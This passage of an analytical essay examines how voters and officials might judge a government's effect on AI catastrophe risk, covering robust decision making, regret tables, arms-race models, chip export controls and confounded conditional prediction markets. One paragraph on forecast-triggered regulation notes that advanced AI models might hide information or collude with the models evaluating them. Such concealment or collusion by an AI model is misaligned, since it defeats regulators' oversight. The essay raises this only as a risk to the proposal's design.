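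If all estimates must agree, a forecaster has to withhold judgement even when a government lowers the risk on 99 defensible estimates and raises it on only one, just as if the estimates had split evenly. Magnus Vinding, whose essay shared second place in the competition, proposed degrees of preference instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by half their combined width. In the example, the first government's risk ranges from 5% to 10%. If the second government's risk is known to be 8%, the midpoints differ by 0.5 points and half the combined width is 2.5 points, so the first government is preferable to a degree of 0.2.

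One of the judges objected that nobody knows exactly where such a range ends. If the highest defensible estimate were 11% instead of 10%, the midpoints would be equal and the preference would disappear. At 12%, the second government would be preferable. The midpoint therefore depends on the most extreme estimates, which are usually the hardest to defend or rule out.

### The need to choose anyway

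The objection that a voter still has to choose applies here too. Greaves describes a sceptic who says that rational people should settle on a probability, by whatever means, and then choose the option with the best expected outcome. Someone who calls the effect on AI risk unknowable but votes for a candidate because of AI has made an unstated judgement about that effect, much like a voter who weighs the candidates' traits without a scorecard.

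Withholding judgement can also mean missing a guaranteed reduction in risk. Suppose one programme lowers AI risk by 1.5 points if rivalry between states is the main danger, but raises it by 1 point if it isn't. Another raises risk by 1 point if rivalry is the main danger, but lowers it by 1.5 points if it isn't. Together they lower risk by half a point in either case. If the probability that rivalry is the main danger could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, neither programme on its own is clearly better than doing nothing. Someone who considers them one at a time could therefore reject both and miss the half-point reduction.

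A defender can reply that a sensible planner would consider the programmes together, and that a single number may hide more than a range does. In the example of the two governments, the midpoint of the extreme estimates is a half-point reduction in risk. But the evidence does not show that the extremes deserve equal weight, and someone who gave the higher estimate 70% would get a half-point increase. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not tell how much it depended on the weights.

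On this view, a voter can say that AI risk doesn't settle the matter and decide on other grounds, such as taxes or the courts. This is a fair answer for someone who actually chooses that way. Somebody still has to judge which estimates are defensible, though, and leaving out a single pessimistic one can be enough to produce a ranking. The estimates and the reasons for including them therefore need to be as public as a single number would be.

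Greaves herself is unsure how serious the problem is. She notes that people constantly choose jobs and university courses with good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most learn to live with this, and she thinks being paralysed by every such decision is closer to an illness than to wisdom. Cluelessness is therefore compatible with voting, but it is a reason to doubt claims that AI risk obviously requires a vote for one side.

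### Looking for policies that work in many futures

Officials have the same difficulty when they choose a policy, but they have more options than a voter. Since the early 2000s, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, have developed a method called robust decision making for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how likely different futures are or how actions lead to results. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) explains that the method uses computation to improve decisions without needing better predictions.

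Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps.

1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, options and main uncertainties.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions that make the plan fail.
4. They compare ways to fix those weaknesses, and repeat the process with an improved plan.

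In one case, RAND tested a Californian water agency's plan in 200 possible futures. Costs were too high in nearly 120 of them, mainly when three things happened together: less rain fell, less of it reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency could keep the same early investments but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the number of futures with excessive costs to about 30. The agency adopted it along with some extra recycling and storage, which brought the number down to 25.

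Another case involved uncertainty about a government's behaviour. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a law that supported insurance against terrorism. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without the law, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. RAND tried every level of compensation from 0% to 100%, along with thousands of combinations of other assumptions. Renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any level except zero. Analysts didn't have to predict what Congress would do, because renewal looked good across most of the possibilities.

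### A regret table for AI rules

A policy's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result available in that future. The minimax regret rule compares policies across several futures and picks the one whose largest regret is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policy using 100 different model structures. As the title indicates, the robust choice there is to cut emissions faster, so a robust policy isn't necessarily a cautious compromise.

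The table below uses invented figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe. If AI progress is fast, light rules let dangerous faults through. If rivalry is close, strict rules hold back careful developers and may let a careless rival overtake them. The third policy starts with light rules and tightens them when tests or accidents reveal a danger.

| Policy | Risk with fast progress | Risk with close rivalry | Regret with fast progress | Regret with close rivalry | Largest regret |
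|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 4% | 3% | 0 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Light rules | 9% | 2% | 5 points | 0 points | 5 points |
| Rules triggered by evidence | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

Rules triggered by evidence are close to the best policy in both futures, though not the best in either, so they are the minimax regret choice. They also have the lowest expected risk if the chance of fast progress is between about 6% and 58%. Two people who put that chance at 10% and 55% could therefore support the same policy without settling their disagreement.

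The result depends on which futures are in the table. Suppose a third future is added, in which the evidence of danger arrives too late to act on, and the risk is 5% with strict rules, 12% with light rules and 10% with triggered rules. The largest regret for triggered rules rises to 5 points, while for strict rules it stays at 1. Strict rules are now the minimax regret choice, even if the third future is very unlikely, because minimax regret ignores probabilities. And no analysis can include a future nobody has thought of, which is DiGiovanni's original complaint.

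Analysts using RAND's method can replace minimax regret with robust satisficing, which means looking for a policy that does well enough in as many futures as possible. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this approach as a rule for long-term policy. One difficulty is that analysts who count futures may be assuming probabilities without noticing. A plan that fails in 25 of 200 futures is better than one that fails in 120 only if those 25 aren't much more likely than the rest.

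### Designing policies and choosing governments

Robust decision making works best when people can change the options. The water agency found a weakness in its plan and fixed it by adding a five-year review. A voter who finds a weakness in a candidate can't revise the candidate's platform, and has to accept or reject all of the candidate's views together.

The table is also harder to fill in for a government than for a policy. A government may choose strict or light rules after it takes office, so if AI progress is fast, the risk under it could be anywhere from 4% to 9%. If the same is true of the alternative government, a voter could regret either choice by up to 5 points, so the method can't rank the two. To narrow the ranges, the voter would have to forecast what each government will do, which the method was supposed to avoid.

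The method is more useful for finding measures worth recommending to whoever wins. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible American strategies and identify several "no-regret steps" to start with. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents. Resilience mainly protects profits in Jackson's milder scenarios, but in the harsher ones it may determine whether companies or even countries survive. This is a good case for resilience against accidents that people can recover from, but resilience would help much less against a catastrophe that killed everyone.

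Someone has to specify what evidence would trigger a rule and what the response would be. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities. But each policy covers one company, and an emergency might involve several companies, cloud providers and agencies that have never seen one another's plans. Mengesha proposes a public registry where they would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.

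Timing is a further problem. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early and adjust quickly as conditions change. A rule that takes effect only after a model demonstrates a dangerous ability may come too late, as in the third future above.

### Letting forecasts trigger regulation

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes acting on forecasts of danger before anyone has demonstrated the danger. A government agency or outside body would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to the leading companies' code, training runs and research notes. These models would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the companies carried on as planned. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation, most naturally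 a pause in developing more advanced models. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

Each question would be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In one of Abaluck's hypothetical examples, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without extra safeguards against biological misuse. The forecasting models would estimate the chance that an incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 playing a substantial part.

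The proposal doesn't require anyone to decide whether a government is good or bad for AI risk overall, but it depends on reliable forecasts of rare disasters, which Abaluck acknowledges don't exist yet. In June 2026 the best AI models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. He would first test the models on more frequent events, such as release dates and laboratory benchmarks, and use superforecasters alongside them until the models caught up. Someone persuaded by DiGiovanni would ask why skill at predicting release dates should carry over to predicting catastrophes.

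Even fairly accurate forecasts could produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 planned releases would be dangerous, and the system catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. That would lead to about 59 pauses, about 50 of them unnecessary. The pauses might still be worthwhile if the other nine prevented disasters. But Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed.

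Abaluck says that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action, but he doesn't set a threshold and leaves lower levels for separate analysis. He also suggests that the headline figure could be the largest of the separate risks, which might understate the total. Four independent disasters with a 3% chance each would produce a headline figure of 3%, although the chance of at least one would be about 11%.

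Companies would have a reason to hide information that might get them shut down, and advanced AI models might hide it themselves or collude with the models evaluating them. Abaluck proposes heavy penalties, audits and a varied set of evaluators whose identities the companies don't know, but he concedes that regulators probably can't prevent all concealment by AI models.

A forecast of danger also doesn't show which response would reduce the danger. If releasing a model carries a 3% risk but a rival will soon release a similar one, a pause might lower the risk only to 2.5%. Abaluck accepts that decisions need forecasts of what would happen under each possible response, and says his conditional forecasts are better for showing that some action is necessary than for choosing the right one.

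The trigger works only if the government obeys it. An administration that dislikes the result could raise the threshold or cancel the programme, especially if the programme rests on an executive order. A forecaster comparing two governments would have to estimate how likely each is to obey the trigger.

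## Which influences outweigh the others

Even supporters of the Trump administration weighed the channels differently, according to the AI policy researcher Jason Hausenloy (2025). The national security hawks agreed that China must not be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some wanted to speed up American companies, while others wanted to hold China back. Hausenloy thought the choice depended on how much an official feared AI itself. Winning the race is worth little if the winner can't control the AI it builds, so officials who fear losing control have more reason to obstruct China than to accelerate America.

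### Speed

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected much more risk from rapid progress than from slow progress. But the panel's answers don't show how much of that added risk a government could prevent by slowing progress.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and aim to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, danger builds up with each month that a capable AI is in use and with each gain in ability from training a stronger one. Safety research gradually reduces both dangers. If the companies race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may use to make its AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

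The economist Li Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative. The numbers also depend on how quickly safety research produces results. If companies learned nothing from that research, and all the danger came from the use of capable models, going slowly would only add months of exposure to that danger. So someone who doubts that researchers can learn much before the dangerous systems exist has less reason to want a delay.

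Governments may also have little control over the pace of AI progress. On an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI, a research group, the best models gained about 14 points a year from September 2024, four months before Trump took office. The rate didn't visibly change after he took office. This is weak evidence, because four months is a short baseline and progress might have slowed if Harris had won.

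Gan's model gives another reason for doubt. Halving the share of computing power that companies use for capability research, from 50% to 25%, moves the finish only from 18 months to 22, because their total computing power doubles every six months. By the same formula, a 69-month timetable requires a share of about 0.06%, which is close to a ban. So even if speed affects AI risk more than anything else, it could contribute little to the difference between two governments when neither would consider such a drastic limit.

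### Whether a lead buys caution

A larger American lead could let the United States be more cautious, or it could make China hurry. Both effects appear in a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

1. A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
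3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the cost, ε/*n*, when

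s = μ / (en).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity makes them less careful. A higher μ makes them more careful, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, worked out from the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
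|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Its safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

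That formula captures much of the argument about China. A larger lead makes the leader more careful only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity. Suppose chip restrictions widen the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 50% to 37.5%, so the restrictions make a disaster more likely even though they widened the lead as intended.

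In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. The odds of an unsafe choice were also nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

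If countries behave as the players did, a larger American lead would make the United States calmer and China more reckless, which could in turn make the United States more reckless. But the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and the researchers hadn't planned to test it. The results supported neither of their planned hypotheses, which concerned the level of risk and players' attitudes to it.

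Much also depends on how bad it would be to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing, with a safety level of 0.85, and a moratorium, with a safety level of 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*. If *W* is 0.1 and both countries observe the moratorium, even the loser gets 0.9. If the safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, a country that races can expect 0.85 at most, so neither would gain by breaking the moratorium. If *W* is 0.5, the loser gets only 0.5, so the country that is behind might well break it.

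The American case for racing assumes a very high *W*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises the argument as a belief that a decisive Chinese advantage in AI would end American economic and military dominance. Axios thinks this belief explains why the federal government had so little interest in regulating AI in mid-2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the same belief could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

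### What export controls have done to China's computing power

Export controls are the main way American governments have tried to widen the lead, and their effect on chip production looks large. The controls keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so its factories can't pack as many transistors onto each chip. They also limit China's supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, compared with 23 million for its American rival Nvidia. Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory.

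To credit the controls with this gap, we need to know what would have happened without them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) points out that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first advanced lithography machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, hadn't blocked the sale. With more of these machines and state support, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC.

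China's access to computing power has suffered less than its production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total with those chips included at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the world total, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

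| How China gets the computing power | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Renting it, mostly from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Making chips in China | 904,000 | 32% |
| Buying foreign chips legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 16% |

On these figures, China gets about half of its computing power by smuggling chips or renting them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000, but the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that he believed smuggling was happening, but he didn't say how many chips had reached China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The November block on remote access may make renting harder, and McGuire (2026) says in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI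 Chip Smuggling?* that it closes a major loophole.

Looser US export controls don't automatically give China more chips. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimated that a January rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, mostly Nvidia's H200, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture that year. But AI Central reports that in April Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales in China, because Beijing was steering companies towards Chinese suppliers. A forecaster who assumed China would buy whatever the US allowed would have overestimated the rule's immediate effect.

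Huang has called the controls a failure that gave China more reason to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that domestic companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But that may not be many chips, because the market is short of them. Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei's computing output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect.

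Caution depends on the lead in AI models, where the controls have achieved less. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. The two findings are compatible, since a small difference in test scores can take months to make up.

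Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a seven-month lead could reduce the risk. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the total danger accumulated over time. A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39, and each month of delay lowers *H* by at most 0.083. If American companies together used the whole lead to slow down, *H* could fall to about 0.80 and the chance of catastrophe to about 55%. That is much lower than 75%, but still far above the 4.1% under a common rule. The companies would have to slow down together, because one that is seven months ahead of China but two weeks ahead of another American company has almost no time to slow down on its own.

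### Whether a war over Taiwan would lower AI risk

A war over Taiwan would be a disaster regardless of its effect on AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reports estimates that it would cost the United States 6.6% of GDP and China 11% in the first year. People who forecast AI risk also need to know how such a war would affect that risk, because governments differ in how likely they are to deter or provoke one.

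*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would almost certainly slow AI down, and cites an estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. If the war simply postponed the race in Gan's model by 20 months, and safety researchers kept learning at the rate Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 22%.

A comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that if the United States lost its chips from Taiwan, China might have about as much computing power, and neither side would have a lead that left it room for caution. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, equally capable sides take no precautions when they know each other's capabilities.

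Both calculations use extreme assumptions. Safety research probably wouldn't continue normally during a war, and China's own chip supply might not survive one. The answer depends mainly on which country would have more working chips afterwards and whether anyone would use the delay to make AI safer. Efforts to widen the lead could also make a conflict more likely. Lawfare warns that chip controls and rapid American progress might convince Beijing that it must slow American AI.

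### Whether rules change what companies do

The clearest evidence that rules change companies' behaviour comes from chips, where the limits are numerical. When the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed two chips for the Chinese market with slower connections but about the same computing speed as its restricted ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year. After the government tightened the rule, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but enough memory bandwidth to run finished models well. China bought about 1.5 million H20s.

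Nvidia changed its products each time, but only in the ways the rule measured. Similarly, if a rule requires AI developers to pass a particular test, their models might pass it and still be dangerous in other ways.

Rules are weaker when companies have to police themselves. McGuire describes how Nvidia certified Megaspeed, a Singapore company, as a cloud provider in November 2023, when Megaspeed had no customers and hardly any money. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to get chips from Nvidia's other customers. Investigators have not yet established whether Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

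There is less evidence about AI developers themselves, and some of it is discouraging. Fudan University's commentary on the 2026 AI Index notes that regulation has increased while the average score on a developer transparency index has fallen from 58 to 40. Recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362. These trends give little support to the claim that more rules automatically mean more openness, but they don't show that the rules failed, since more people now use AI and companies might have disclosed even less without regulation.

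Gan's figures suggest that the kind of rule matters more than the number of rules.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Every company spends 25% of its computing power on safety | 53.6% |
| Outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it | About 40% |
| A common limit on computing power for capability research | 4.1% |

The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan used to set up the model, so it isn't independent evidence. Audits with no cap, such as those in the White House agreement of September 2026, could make companies more careful. But they wouldn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each company would still gain as much from moving faster.

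### Government or corporate control

A government could also take charge of the most advanced systems, which could make AI safer by ending the race between American companies. In Gan's main scenario, removing their contest for first place would alone close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, or 65% under a more conservative way of dividing the credit. Hausenloy warns that a government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI would probably lead China to start its own, and would shift authority from technical experts to bureaucrats and military planners.

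A government can control what an AI company does without owning it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models took only a letter imposing a licence requirement, with no new law from Congress.

Whether a government's power over AI makes people safer depends on whether the government respects legal limits. Suppose a single national project would cut the risk of losing control of AI from 10% to 6%, but would add 12 percentage points of risk that the country's leaders use AI to seize power if the government ignored legal limits. With a 10% chance that the government ignores those limits, the project lowers total risk by 2.8 points. With a 50% chance, it raises total risk by 2 points. The two effects balance when the chance is one in three.

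Some people who fear extinction above all argue that an autocratic government could stop AI more easily than a democracy could, because it would have to convince fewer people and could ignore those who like AI products. But an autocrat could restart development just as easily, and would have strong reasons to keep the most powerful systems for the state.

Neither a government nor a company can count on being alone at the frontier for long. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Someone who thinks four months is too short to seize power should worry less about who controls the leading system and more about everyone else who will soon have a similar one.

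### One government, three verdicts

In the invented example below, three analysts agree that a government speeds up AI (+2), widens the lead over China (−2), introduces audits (−1) and gains more power over advanced systems (+1). A positive score means more risk. Each analyst divides ten units of weight among these four channels. A score of 1 with a weight of 1 raises the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

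| Channel | Score | Weight for an analyst who mainly fears China | Weight for one who mainly fears haste and abuse of power | Weight for one who spreads the weight | What would raise the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Researchers use a delayed release to find and fix serious faults |
| Rivalry | −2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | American companies slow down together when their lead grows |
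| Rules | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Companies cancel or change releases because of audits |
| Control | +1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Officials defy a court order about their use of AI |
| **Net effect** | | **down 0.7 points** | **up 0.9 points** | **none** | |

A mistake about rivalry would also change the forecast most for the analyst who mainly fears China. If widening the lead provokes a race and the score for rivalry should be +2, that analyst's forecast changes from a 0.7-point reduction in risk to a 1.3-point increase, with the same weights.

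## Whether a conditional forecast measures a government's effect

An analyst who distrusts all three sets of weights could ask people to bet instead. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.30 means traders put its chance at roughly 30%. In a conditional prediction market, the bets count only if some condition is met. For example, a contract might pay $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2032, with every bet refunded if a certain party loses the next election. Traders therefore don't need a view about who will win, and the price is an estimate of P(catastrophe | the party wins). A second market, which counts only if the party loses, estimates P(catastrophe | the party loses), and the analyst can compare the two.

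The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision-makers use such pairs of prices as advice. A company's board, for example, could compare what traders expect its shares to be worth if it dismisses the chief executive with what they expect if it doesn't. Hanson calls the idea futarchy when a government uses it. His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, include the choice of US president among the decisions that markets could inform. They also mention "decision selection bias", a problem that Hanson and his critics still argue about.

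The two prices have the same problem as the espresso machine example. They estimate P(A|B), but a voter needs P(A|do(B)). The panels that answer smaller conditional questions also have this problem, even though their members don't bet.

### A party that looks dangerous but has no effect

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident before the next election. One party promises strict AI rules. It has an 80% chance of winning if there is an accident, because voters would be frightened, and a 40% chance otherwise. An accident would also suggest that the technology is dangerous, so the later risk of catastrophe is 10% after an accident and 2% without one. The promised rules do nothing, and these risks are the same whoever wins.

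| | Accident before the election | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party wins | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| The party loses | 4% | 48% | 52% |

An accident came first in 16 of the 48 cases where the party wins, or one third. The risk if it wins is therefore

⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 2% = 4.7%.

When the party loses, an accident came first in only 4 cases out of 52, or one in 13, and the risk is

1/13 × 10% + 12/13 × 2% = 2.6%.

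Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who treated the gap between them as the party's effect would wrongly conclude that strict rules add two percentage points of risk. The same mistake can also hide a real benefit. If the rules cut the risk by a quarter in every case, the forecast for a win would still be 3.5%, and the party would have to cut the risk by about 44% to appear harmless.

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes a forecast like this. FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage. The model answered 62% if Congress paused the training of the most advanced systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that this Congress would pass one only after some great shock. That is a sensible answer to the question, but a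 legislator who used it to decide how to vote would conclude that a pause makes disaster nearly eight times as likely, which the model didn't believe.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) illustrates the general point with a presidential election. Voters must choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and want to know which choice is more likely to lead to a North Korean nuclear attack. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. Kim Jong-un keeps power in four of them and attacks in two of those four. Clinton wins in three of the seven states and Bush in four, with one attack under each. The conditional forecast of an attack is therefore 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush. But the election result does not affect Kim's behaviour in any state, so the risk is 2/7 whichever candidate voters elect. Clinton looks worse only because Kim is still in power in two thirds of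 the states where she wins and in half of those where Bush wins.

One reader objected that people would know by election day whether Kim had fallen. Once they know, the two forecasts give the same risk, which is zero if he has fallen and 1/2 if he hasn't. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when people trade before they learn about the common cause. So the market could mislead voters in June but be nearly right in November, once traders know whether Kim has fallen.

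Some common causes are never observed. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses a play-money market that put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and at an implied 5.4% if it didn't. The gap could arise because NATO and Russian aircraft would clash, but also because a no-fly zone would show that NATO's leaders were bolder than anyone had realised, and bold leaders might do other dangerous things. Likewise, a forecast of AI risk "if the president signs a treaty" partly reflects what kind of president would sign one.

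### The two coins

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight used an example with two coins to argue that these problems would remain even if the decision simply followed the prices. Hanson's supporters could hope otherwise, since nothing besides the prices could then influence both the decision and the outcome.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. People trade a contract on each coin that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Anyone who wants heads should flip coin A, so one might expect its price to be a cent higher.

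Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and announced that traders would learn the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. As Dynomight had predicted, traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's, even though everyone knew that coin B's chance of heads was 59%.

The traders were behaving sensibly. Consider someone who pays a price *p* for coin B before the announcement.

1. With probability 0.59, coin B turns out to be the heads kind. Its price rises above coin A's, the organiser flips it, and the trader gains 1 − *p*.
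2. With probability 0.41, it turns out to be the tails kind. Its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A, and the trader gets the money back.

The expected profit is 0.59 × (1 − *p*), which is positive at any price below $1. The break-even price is therefore $1. Traders might stop short of that if they feared that the organiser would end up flipping the wrong coin. If that happens with probability α whichever kind coin B is, the trader breaks even when

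p = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

An α of 14%, for example, gives a price of about $0.90, and traders who don't want to tie up their money for a small gain would bid less. If α is 50%, the choice of coin doesn't depend on what people learn about it, and the price is exactly $0.59.

In Bailey's market the prices were right by the close, after the announcement. Dynomight then proposed a version where they needn't be. Each day has a 1 in 30 chance of ending the market immediately and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing the truth about coin B, so each is equally likely to come first. While coin B has the higher price, a trader breaks even when

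½ × 0.59(1 − p) + ½ × (0.59 − p) = 0,

which gives a price of about $0.74. If the market ends before anyone learns the truth, the organiser flips coin B, the worse coin. The mistake costs only one percentage point here, but it can be much larger. With a chance *q* that coin B is the heads kind, the break-even price is 2*q*/(1 + *q*), and this is above $0.60 whenever *q* is more than about 43%. The organiser could therefore pass over a coin with a 60% chance of heads for one with a 43% chance.

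Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can solve this as long as the market cancels bets below some price. Traders win or lose nothing when bets are cancelled, so their beliefs about what would have happened in those cases can't affect what they are willing to pay.

In an election, coin A corresponds to a candidate with a long record on AI, and coin B to a newcomer who could turn out very good or very bad. Suppose the campaign is likely to reveal which, and voters would reject a bad newcomer. A trader who bets before then knows that bets on the newcomer count only if the newcomer wins, and that a newcomer who wins will probably be a good one. The forecast therefore makes the newcomer look safer than they are. This bias depends on voters reacting to what they learn about AI. If they vote on the cost of living and ignore AI, the election is like the case where α is 50%, and this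 particular bias disappears.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices that shouldn't be taken at face value. But he says the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then uses that information to decide. Organisers can avoid this sequence by announcing exactly when the decision will come and using the prices from just before it. They can also let insiders trade, so that the price already reflects what the decision-makers know. If they don't know when they'll want to decide, they can hold a market at each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option beside coin A and coin B.

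*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds random decisions as a remedy. A board could commit to rolling two dice and, if both came up one, tossing a coin to decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. Traders who bet on what happens after a double one know that only the coin determined the choice, so the difference between the prices for dismissing and keeping the executive is an estimate of the causal effect. Random dismissals are expensive, and Hanson thinks it cheaper for an organisation to reject at random about 5% of the changes it would otherwise adopt. This gives a good estimate of what happens without a change, but the estimate of what happens with a change may still be biased.

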